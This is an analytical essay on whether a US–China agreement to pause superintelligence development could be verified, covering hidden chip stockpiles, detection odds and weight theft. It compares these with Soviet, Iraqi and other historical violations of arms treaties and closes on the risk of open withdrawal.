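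But the same uncertainty about a rival's progress that leads one government to hold back can lead another to attack. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. If it fears a sudden jump and can't tell how close its rival is, it may decide that waiting is too dangerous.

Drexler thinks growing certainty about which side is winning could be just as dangerous, because the losing side might take extreme steps before it was too late.

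An agreement would therefore be safer if each government were confident that the other was complying, but unsure that a breakout would bring victory. Drexler's proposed inspections fit this aim because they would verify limits on weapons while letting each country conceal some details of how its weapons work. The Modern War Institute's analysis also suggests that American officials should avoid sweeping public claims about AI wonder weapons, since a rival that believed them would have more reason to race or attack.

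## Secret projects in Plan A: how much hidden computing capacity would matter

An agreement can make a breakout less tempting by leaving a cheater with very few chips. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", relies on this. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. During those years, each government has to worry about what the other could do with chips that inspectors missed.

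The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments follow their interests and cheat when it pays. It is therefore more informative about Chinese cheating than American cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the reasoning, but the blog's author wrote some of Plan A and is enthusiastic about it, so this is not an independent assessment.

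### How the plan prevents a lead

The United States and China make their deal in 2029, about a year before AI could have taken over the programming work in AI research. Several alarming releases have convinced Washington that it cannot control AI while the race continues. China has similar fears and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training better models, but only in licensed data centres that both governments monitor, and only up to a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In 2035 the governments stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. They spend the next five years using expert-level systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, and development resumes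 in 2040.

The AI Futures Project also wants "total research transparency", in which companies would open almost all their AI research to everyone, keeping back mainly customers' data and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR supports the idea in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, because outsiders could check directly whether a company was breaking a rule. But the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead over China, and the researcher expects governments to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors.

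A lead could also come from economic growth. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore confines the fastest AI-driven industry to special zones that all the parties monitor.

These rules leave little room for a legal lead, so a country that wanted one would need chips that nobody else knew about.

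### From diverted chips to a hidden stock

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Under Plan A, these companies sell new chips only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the shipments. Inspectors use the companies' sales records to trace chips already in use, most of which are in data centres the size of small cities. The owners then move their chips to licensed sites.

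A government that expected such a deal could start hiding chips before it signed. In a supplement on secret projects, the AI Futures Project considers a Chinese effort that begins a year early. It estimates an 80% chance that, if both governments carry out their plans competently, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

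The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The scenario's secret-project branch assumes about 500,000. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, according to one of the scenario's authors in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, and about half of this is used for AI research.

| Estimate | Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of world AI compute | Compared with world research compute |
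|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Secret-project branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The median does not account for the chance that inspectors or spies later find the chips. The smaller stock in the branch may reflect some such losses, or just a less successful diversion.

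Astral Codex Ten says that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5%, or 3 million H100e, a little above the top of the supplement's range. The 1.5% may be the high estimate rounded up, or the median stock as a share of research compute alone, which is also 1.5%.

It also says the United States could be sure of finding at least 98.5% of China's chips. That does not follow from a worldwide estimate, because China has only a small share of the world's compute. If China had 6% of the world's compute in 2029, or 12 million H100e, the median hidden stock would be an eighth of its chips, and a hidden stock of 3 million would be a quarter.

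Hiding such a large share may be possible, because smugglers have already evaded American export controls on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute and more than the hidden stock in Plan A's branch. Indictments and investigative reports account for less than half of that median. Individual cases are even harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries. At the same price per chip, those shipments would contain only about 440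 more chips.

The comparison with smuggling is not exact. Smugglers did not have to get past Chinese auditors or inspectors in the chip factories, and many of their customers probably use the chips for ordinary work, whereas a secret project would have to keep its chips hidden while running them for years. But the smuggling evidence suggests that a government with a year to prepare could obtain the chips.

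### Why the project takes more than a decade

One reader of the scenario worked out that the secret project in the branch would reach expert-level AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The agreement is fully in place by early 2030, and in an unrestricted race superintelligence would arrive in about 2031. The reader asked the AI Futures Project why the secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, and one of the authors replied that the project would have far less compute.

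Gan's rule that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research gives a rough check. The 500,000 H100e in the branch are one two-hundredth of the world's research compute, so research would be about 14 times slower, and one year's work would take 14 years, finishing in 2044. This matches the reader's date, perhaps only by chance, since the AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model. By the same rule, the project would take about 22 years with the lowest stock in the range, eight with the median and six with the highest.

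These times may be too long, because they compare the secret project with all the AI research in the world. In a race, companies duplicate much of one another's work. If the fastest company had only a fifth of the research compute and would still finish in a year, the project in the branch would need about six years, and a project with the median stock would need less than four.

Chips also wear out. A participant in the discussion thought most would fail after about five years of use. If half failed every five years, only about 70,000 of the original 500,000 would still work after 14 years, unless the project could get replacements or ran them gently.

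On the 14-year schedule, the other side could discover the project after 12 years, restart its own research with the world's much larger legal stock of chips, and still finish first. But this would be a race to superintelligence in about a year, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win in this branch at less than 10%. To win, the project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. But the group is not very confident in its analysis. It says in *Plan A*, under suggestions for further work, that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

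### How inspectors might find the project

Sales records are the most direct evidence. If Nvidia sold 10,000 chips to a company that can show inspectors only 8,000, the inspectors know that 2,000 are missing, even if they don't know where. This works best for chips made after the deal, because a government that had prepared for a year could have false records ready for the older ones.

Power use and heat might reveal a large site. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need up to 350 megawatts, not counting cooling. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing, and the project could spread them over many small sites. Using many sites would make the project harder to detect, but also slower if the sites had to exchange a lot of data.

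Intelligence agencies and defectors have more opportunities to expose a secret project as time passes. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion pointed out that as managers and staff change, somebody is more likely to object or talk. Some might also be tempted to sell the chips. Another participant put the chance that spies would discover a secret project at over 70%, though this was a guess about a different agreement, in which the two countries had also destroyed their chip factories.

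Even a low annual chance of discovery adds up. If it were 10% a year, the other side would have a 77% chance of finding a 14-year project before it finished, but only a 47% chance of finding a six-year one. A larger hidden stock of computing capacity is therefore dangerous partly because the project finishes sooner, leaving less time to discover it. But a larger stock should also be easier to find, so the annual chance of discovery might be higher.

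Some of Plan A's methods for detecting secret projects do not exist yet. By 2040 in the scenario, both governments are very confident that there is no secret project, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and can check what AI systems are doing without seeing private data. One author thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely if development pauses at expert level, and about 95% likely with superintelligence. Another is less sure of detection without these methods, but says the other side would still very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e. A lie detector would help only if the officials who knew about the project agreed to take the test.

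The licensed data centres also need new technology so that inspectors can tell whether declared chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to secretly train a forbidden model. Astral Codex Ten expects this technology to take one or two years to develop. One proposal is to erase the chips' memory at short intervals so that a forbidden training run could not accumulate progress, but in a first test this took about 24 hours for a single rack and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. If China had 10 million H100e at licensed sites and could secretly misuse 5% of them, or 500,000, it would double the hidden stock in the branch without hiding another chip.

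### Shared research could help the cheat

Total research transparency would also give new methods to a secret project. Plan A acknowledges that a fundamentally better method would reach any secret project at once. It therefore calls for most progress under the agreement to come from building more data centres, which a secret project could not copy.

They also hope that companies will look for fewer new methods if competitors can use them immediately. Regulators would then steer the remaining research towards methods that need very large amounts of compute or huge collections of training tasks. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion reports that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, has agreed that transparency alone would not slow research enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

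Another participant doubted that regulators could slow progress in training methods by more than half. The participant imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about training data that seems only to make its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model has also become more capable, but by the time American officials raise this with India's, several other companies have copied the technique. Nobody starts a diplomatic crisis over it because nothing terrible has happened.

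A slowdown still makes a large difference over a decade. One estimate in the discussion was that better software makes each unit of compute 100 to 1,000 times as productive every ten years. At the lower rate, 500,000 H100e could do after ten years what would have taken 50 million at the start. If regulators halved the pace, the gain would be only tenfold, and the same 500,000 could do the work of 5 million.

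No plausible amount of regulation would help if somebody published a way to build superintelligence with a few thousand chips. One participant therefore wanted to restrict the research itself to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would still learn of any breakthrough, and each could use it secretly. Plan A can limit a secret project only as long as building the most powerful AI takes a lot of compute.

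### A long pause could let a small project catch up

Until 2035 the secret project has to catch up with a legal limit that keeps rising. For the next five years the limit stays fixed, and the project can keep working. The reader who worked out the dates also asked why the project would still be trying to reach expert level in the 2040s, when everybody else had been using expert-level AI for years, and whether it would need to do only the last part of the work.

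A secret project might reach superintelligence well before the planned restart if it could steal the weights of a legal model. Astral Codex Ten says that the licensed data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and that guards would search everyone who left. These precautions might stop a hacker, but a government would have better opportunities to steal from a data centre on its own territory. On the reader's dates, the secret project needs only about a year to get from expert level to superintelligence, so a successful theft in 2035 might bring superintelligence in about 2036. Protecting the weights may therefore matter more than finding the last 1% of the chips.

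Better hardware also limits how long inspections can work. If chips keep improving, a university computer may eventually be able to train a model that once needed an enormous data centre, and inspectors would then have too many places to search. Astral Codex Ten cites this, the hidden chips and the risk that the deal will collapse as reasons to finish the work within a decade or two.

Some critics would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips and stop AI development for much longer. One of the AI Futures Project's authors replied that a project with 100,000 hidden chips would be more dangerous in that world than under Plan A. By 2040 it might have improved its methods tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else had anything comparable. Under Plan A, its rivals would have much better AI and far more compute than it did.

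The critic thought the opposite. In a world full of data centres and robots, a secretly superior AI would have a lot to seize. Without them, it would have to build an army first, and other countries would notice. The author did not think the answer was obvious. It probably depends on whether a decisive advantage needs factories and robots or only a very capable AI.

### A country could sign in order to cheat

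According to the scenario, a secret project with a chance of victory below 10% is not worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from signing Plan A and running a secret project even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow American progress.

The argument combines two decisions, whether to sign the agreement and whether to cheat on it. China may well gain by signing, and Plan A needs it to gain. But China gets the American slowdown whether or not it cheats, so the slowdown is no reason to start a secret project. A secret project makes sense only if its chance of winning outweighs the risk of losing the agreement.

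However, a low chance of victory is not enough to deter cheating. A project that stays hidden but makes too little progress may leave China almost no worse off. China loses mainly when the other side finds the project and ends the agreement. With the payoffs from the earlier invented example, mutual restraint is worth 3 and a race is worth 1. Suppose the project has an 8% chance of winning. If victory is worth 5, China gains on average from cheating only when the chance of discovery is also below 8%. If victory is worth 21, it gains whenever that chance is below 72%.

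Plan A therefore needs inspectors who are likely to find a secret project, and few enough hidden chips that the project would be slow. Discovery must also have consequences. If the United States found 200,000 undeclared H100e but kept the agreement because it valued the pause, China would have had little reason not to cheat. Another reader of the blog suggested that this is the real bargain, with the United States accepting that China would cheat a little and eventually leave in return for several years of safety research.

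The same calculation applies to the United States, which has far more chips to divert. The scenario assumes that the United States doesn't cheat, but China would need its own estimate of how much computing capacity the Americans could hide, and that estimate might be larger than 1.4%.

### Why Gan's window is so much shorter

The follower in Gan's main example needs at most 12 months to overtake the leader, whereas Plan A's secret project needs many years, mainly because the two cheaters have very different resources.

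In Gan's model, the follower uses its whole national programme, and its compute keeps growing. The secret project in Plan A has less than about 1% of the world's compute on the median estimate and cannot easily get more. If the 500,000 H100e in the branch could double every six months, as in Gan's model, they would match all the research compute of 2029 in under four years. Joint control of the chip factories is therefore at least as important as finding existing chips.

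The two cheats also have different goals. Gan's follower only has to pass the level at which the leader stopped, and it gets most of the way there by copying. At first, its own research can go no faster than 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, which is close to the median share in Plan A. The secret project in Plan A has to go beyond anything the legal developers have built, so it cannot copy anyone for the last part.

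A longer window makes inspections much easier. By Gan's formula, with the same payoffs, inspectors could deter a 14-year project even if they needed 37 years on average to find one, compared with 31 months for a 12-month breakout. Most projects attempted anyway would still succeed at that detection rate. To let through only 10%, inspectors would have to find a 14-year project in about six years on average, or an eight-year project in about three and a half. This seems achievable for intelligence agencies that are looking for hundreds of thousands of chips.

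Plan A's long window applies only to a project that stays secret. A government could instead expel the inspectors and take over the licensed data centres on its territory. It would then have its whole national programme, as in Gan's model, and the other side might have only months to respond. To deter this, Plan A relies on the threat to destroy those data centres.

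## Biopreparat and other secret treaty violations

Nobody has had to find a secret AI project, so estimates of how well inspectors would detect one are largely guesswork. But governments have secretly broken arms treaties, and in a few cases historians can now date the violation, the first suspicion, the proof and the response. The largest case is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran for about 17 years in breach of a treaty that Moscow had helped write.

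### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a worldwide ban. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections.

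The result was the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It permits work on dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, such as vaccines, so whether a laboratory can legally grow anthrax depends on what its staff intend to do with it. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

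At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had therefore decided to break the treaty before signing it, and never tried to comply. Readers of Plan A worried that China might likewise sign an AI agreement intending to cheat on it.

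### How the programme stayed hidden

Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) distinguishes a first generation of weapons, based on natural germs, from a second that began around 1972 and relied on genetic engineering. The program's civilian cover also predated the treaty. According to the historian Anthony Rimmington, officials began moving weapons production into civilian factories in the 1950s. Construction began in 1957 on a chemical works near Novosibirsk that made ordinary microbiological products but could switch to military ones in a war.

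In April 1974, the government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines. It took over several of these factories and employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people. Its scientists tried to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. The cover was more convincing because some of Biopreparat's civilian work was genuine. By the late 1980s it ran much of the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics.

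Biopreparat was only one part of the programme. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health had their own facilities, and Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, gives a total workforce of 65,000. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

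Historians know most of this from scientists who defected or who talked after the Soviet Union collapsed. The official records remain secret, apart from some Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. The officers who ran the programme have either said nothing or denied its purpose. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the country's leaders made their decisions.

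That limits the best-known inside account, Ken Alibek's 1999 memoir *Biohazard*. Alibek was Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992 and knew its laboratories and factories well, but he is less reliable on earlier events and matters outside the organisation. He suggests that the Red Army deliberately infected German troops near Stalingrad with tularaemia, a bacterial disease, in 1942. The historian Erhard Geissler objects that neither army's records mention this and that the disease was already common in the area. Alibek also describes plans to put germs on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for one.

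### Why Soviet leaders cheated

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon ended the biological programme, a double agent passed on messages claiming that it continued in secret. The National Security Council learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

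The effect of the messages is uncertain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the 2012 book found that they may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the two historians as writing that this false belief may have led to a massive expansion of anthrax work. But in 2014 testimony to the US Congress, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to break the treaty. Nobody refers to it in the Central Committee papers, and Soviet intelligence never identified a place in the United States where a secret programme might be. His interviews with former officials and senior scientists supported the same conclusion.

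This evidence is not conclusive. The papers begin 15 years after the decision, and the false messages arrived during the years when Soviet leaders made it. The two views are also compatible, because a belief in American cheating could have enlarged a programme that the leaders wanted anyway. In either case, the United States had really stopped but had no good way to prove it, because without inspections a country that complies may look much like one that cheats.

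Zilinskas gives more weight to interests inside the Soviet state. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and leading scientists learned to "play the military card" to get money for genetic engineering. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded Brezhnev that the country needed the weapons. Leitenberg also holds a small group responsible: senior members of the Academy of Sciences, the General Staff's biological weapons directorate and officials who oversaw the arms industry. These people gained budgets and status whether or not the weapons gave their country an advantage. An AI laboratory that wanted more chips might argue for a secret project in much the same way.

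The lack of inspectors must also have made the decision easier. The leaders could expect to keep the secret for years, and the treaty set no penalty if somebody exposed it.

### Suspicion, proof and response

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980, the United States publicly asked whether the real cause was a violation of the treaty, but it could not prove this, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate on site until 1992. Its 1994 article in *Science* showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Even this evidence would not have settled in 1980 whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, because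 the treaty permits a country to keep some anthrax for defensive research.

The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in late October 1989. He described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the account. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the defections with revealing the programme's full scale.

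| Event | Date | Time since the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | 4 years |
| First public American accusation | March 1980 | 5 years |
| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 14.5 years |
| First joint American and British protest | March 1990 | 15 years |
| Western experts visit four sites | January 1991 | almost 16 years |
| Russia admits the programme | early 1992 | 17 years |
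| Russia promises access to military sites | September 1992 | 17.5 years |
| Talks on that access end in failure | 1996 | about 21 years |

The West responded promptly but mildly. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His generals were also lying to him, and he was struggling to keep his country together. When Western experts visited four sites in January 1991, they found sterile production tanks, stripped laboratories and evasive officials.

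Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. After more defections, the United States and Britain said that September that the work was continuing, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to do this, which collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Western governments did gain access to the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, where they were offering money to convert the work to civilian use. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

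### Fifteen years of cheating without a decisive lead

This work gave the Soviet Union very little power over its rivals. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and ways to deliver them, but its stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. They would have had to be delivered by medium bombers, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. The likely targets were therefore China and NATO forces in Europe, and NATO could have responded with nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders also could not threaten anyone with these secret weapons without revealing that they had them. The programme was still running when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

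The case therefore shows that a government may cheat on a very large scale for a modest advantage, but it does not show that cheating can win a decisive one.

It still casts doubt on the theory's more hopeful claim that ordinary cooperation returns if a lead is temporary. Suppose cheating goes unnoticed for 14.5 years, after which both sides race. With the earlier payoffs for restraint (3) and a race (1), and a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement survives only if cheating yields no more than about 3.55 a year, only about 18% more than restraint. Even this limit assumes that the other side punishes the cheat once it finds out, which the West barely did.

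The West could perhaps be patient because Soviet biological weapons did not threaten to change the balance of power. A government that feared permanent defeat would probably do more than protest, but it would also need to discover the violation much sooner.

### Reading 14.5 years as a rate of detection

In Gan's main example, inspectors must find a secret project at a rate of about 0.032 a month at the start of the agreement. About 175 months passed between March 1975 and late October 1989. If finding a secret project took that long on average, the rate would be 1/175, or about 0.006 a month, less than a fifth of what the example needs. At that rate, inspectors would catch only about 7% of 12-month breakouts in time, while the example requires 32%.

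By the same formula, this rate would be enough to deter a breakout that needed at least five and a half years. That includes the 14-year secret project in Plan A, though about 38% of such projects would still finish before anyone found them.

In Gan's model, a finding is true, public and good enough to act on. The suspicions about Sverdlovsk did not meet that standard, so the American accusation of March 1980 does not count as the finding. If it did, the rate would rise to 0.017 a month, about half of what is needed.

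However, one case is not enough to estimate how long secret programmes usually stay hidden. If finding a programme took four years on average, about one in 40 would still stay hidden for as long as the Soviet one did. If it took 100 years on average, about one in seven would be found in that time. The Soviet case is consistent with either average. It is also unusual, since historians write about it because it was so large and lasted so long, while few people would remember a violation that inspectors caught in a month. Above all, the treaty had no inspectors, so the case shows roughly what spies and defectors achieved without them.

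### A visible radar and a hidden bomb programme

The Soviet Union broke another treaty in plain view. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along each country's borders, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials could not hide it, so they said it was for tracking satellites.

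The United States accused Moscow of a violation in January 1984, and later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. In October 1989, the same month that Pasechnik defected, the Soviet foreign minister admitted to parliament that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet Union dismantled it before it ever operated. The dispute took six years, but the delay did little harm because a single unfinished radar fell far short of a missile defence. A six-year dispute over the purpose of a data centre would last longer than most of the response windows that Gan calculates.

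Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who were already in the country. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of which were at a site the inspectors visited. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) says that Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War of 1991.

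The world learned how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Even then, it hid parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family quarrel. An AI agreement that allowed visits only to declared data centres would have the same gap that Iraq exploited.

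### When inspections are themselves a threat

Governments often have reasons to refuse more intrusive inspections even when they are not cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that any agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government could use what they learn to attack or to gain an edge in a later arms race. Suppose one could measure access on a scale from 0 to 100. If deterring cheating takes at least 60, and anything above 40 would reveal too much, no agreement is possible. If better technology raised the safe limit to 70, any level from 60 to 70 would work.

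Coe and Vaynman calculate that if openness carried no military risk, two sides could always make a deal, even over a decisive prize, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the victim would know about a breakout immediately and would be no worse off than without an agreement. Meanwhile, both sides would save the expense of arming. An AI pause might still leave the victim worse off, because it would first have to restart its research. But the result suggests that access is at least as serious an obstacle as the size of the prize.

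By 1996 Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam was mainly protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, where they would have learned about his security. They also wanted to question the office that had both hidden the weapons and guarded him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide. In 2003 the United States invaded and found no forbidden weapons.

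If China or the United States refused access to a data centre, the other would likewise have to judge whether the building contained a forbidden training run or was processing intelligence for the armed forces.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the risk. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites anywhere and at any time, but American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included narrower inspections. At a Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. Both governments knew the system might miss some violations but judged it good enough.

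### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, that China "intends to cheat" on any AI agreement. They expect American courts to make American companies obey it, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. China is also behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everybody else down while it sped up. Trachtenberg (2025) argues more broadly in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, for the same institute, that neither China nor Russia wants the kind of stability the United States hopes to get from arms control.

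The difference between the two political systems is a serious concern, because a free press and independent courts make it harder, though not impossible, for an American government to run a large illegal project for years. The United States closed its biological weapons programme, while the Soviet Union kept its own running.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China comes from trade agreements, and their historical precedents are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. Germany is a poor example of undetected cheating because, as they say themselves, other governments knew it was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to act. Coe and Vaynman add that British and French officials thought the intrusive inspections in Germany had worked, and that the British began to worry when the Allies ended them in the 1920s. The weak point was the response to known violations,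 and a treaty with China would need a better response whatever China intended.

Soviet compliance also varied with a treaty's terms. While Biopreparat was developing weapons in violation of a treaty that had no inspections, the same leaders largely carried out the 1987 treaty, letting American inspectors watch the destruction of more than 1,800 missiles. This suggests that a government's character is not enough to predict whether it will cheat, though it does not show that China would comply.

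Being behind the United States gives China a reason to sign but, as with Plan A, does not in itself give it a reason to cheat.

### Data centres and laboratories

Dodge and Hochberg also claim that inspections could not work for AI. They argue that the same model can draft a legal document and, hours later, help with a cyberattack, and inspectors would see no change in any inventory. They add that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. According to a note to the article, the section containing this argument was largely the work of Anthropic's model Claude.

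The argument is strong against a ban on particular uses of AI but weaker against a limit on large training runs, because people can count the chips and measure the electricity those runs need. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep advanced chips out of China, which would require tracking many of the same chips. They cite smuggling as proof that nobody could enforce an agreement, but smuggling weakens export controls too. They could fairly reply that incomplete export controls can still slow China down, whereas one hidden project might make an agreement fail.

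Coe and Vaynman offer a better way to compare AI with earlier weapons, based on how intrusive inspections must be and how much they endanger the country being inspected. Inspections must be more intrusive if the forbidden activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian work. They are more dangerous to the host if it keeps other secrets at the same sites. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships because these took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for military aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and reliable inspections would have exposed too much about each country's defences.

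A large data centre, like a battleship, is slow to build and hard to hide, while a biological weapons laboratory is quicker to build and easier to hide. Its staff can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single tube, using equipment that any vaccine maker might buy. Chips cannot be multiplied this way, so a hidden laboratory is much easier to supply than a hidden data centre of the same importance.

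Work in a data centre is more like work in an aircraft factory, because legal and forbidden work look alike. Operators can also delete the evidence before an inspection, much as Biopreparat's staff sterilised their tanks, and a finished model, like a tube of bacteria, is easy to copy and hide. A data centre may also hold commercial secrets, private data and military work, so governments have most reason to refuse the inspections that would show whether they were complying. Plan A's licensed data centres still need monitoring technology that, like the missile sensor, would show inspectors only whether forbidden training was under way.

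How much inspection an agreement needs also depends on the limit it sets. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country allowed 100 nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. By the same reasoning, an agreement that left both countries with very capable AI could work with weaker inspections than one that banned it.

An AI project might also have far fewer people who could expose it than Biopreparat did. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands, yet none of its directors defected until Pasechnik did in 1989. If the chance of exposure had been 10% a year, as in the earlier example for Plan A, only about one such programme in five would have stayed secret that long. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred researchers and technicians. Pasechnik could escape because his superiors let him travel to France, and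 a government with a few hundred people to watch could keep them all at home.

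## Open and staged withdrawal: what happens when a party leaves

A government that leaves an agreement openly doesn't have to hide its work. It can send the inspectors home, restart its whole national programme and explain its reasons publicly. The other side learns of this at once but may still be too late to respond.

Suppose one of two countries in a pause spends three months preparing to leave. It plans experiments, reassigns engineers and clears space in its data centres, none of which the agreement forbids. It begins the work on the day it announces its withdrawal. Its rival has prepared nothing and needs four months to reach the same point, so the leaver has a four-month lead. If that lead is decisive, even perfect detection has not protected the rival, because it shortened the time to discover the breakout but not the time to respond.

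Treaties usually require a party to give notice before it leaves. If that party had to wait six months with inspectors still in place, its rival could use the time to prepare too. But the notice period is also a promise, and a government that expects leaving to bring it permanent power has little reason to keep it.

### A faster race than the one avoided

Astral Codex Ten considers collapse the biggest risk of moving slowly under Plan A. It notes that Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and that the treaty expired in 2026. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, which is nearly 7% a year if the risk is constant. The author puts the risk from a secret project at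 about 20% and thinks a collapse would be only slightly less harmful than a successful secret project, so withdrawal is the larger danger on these estimates.

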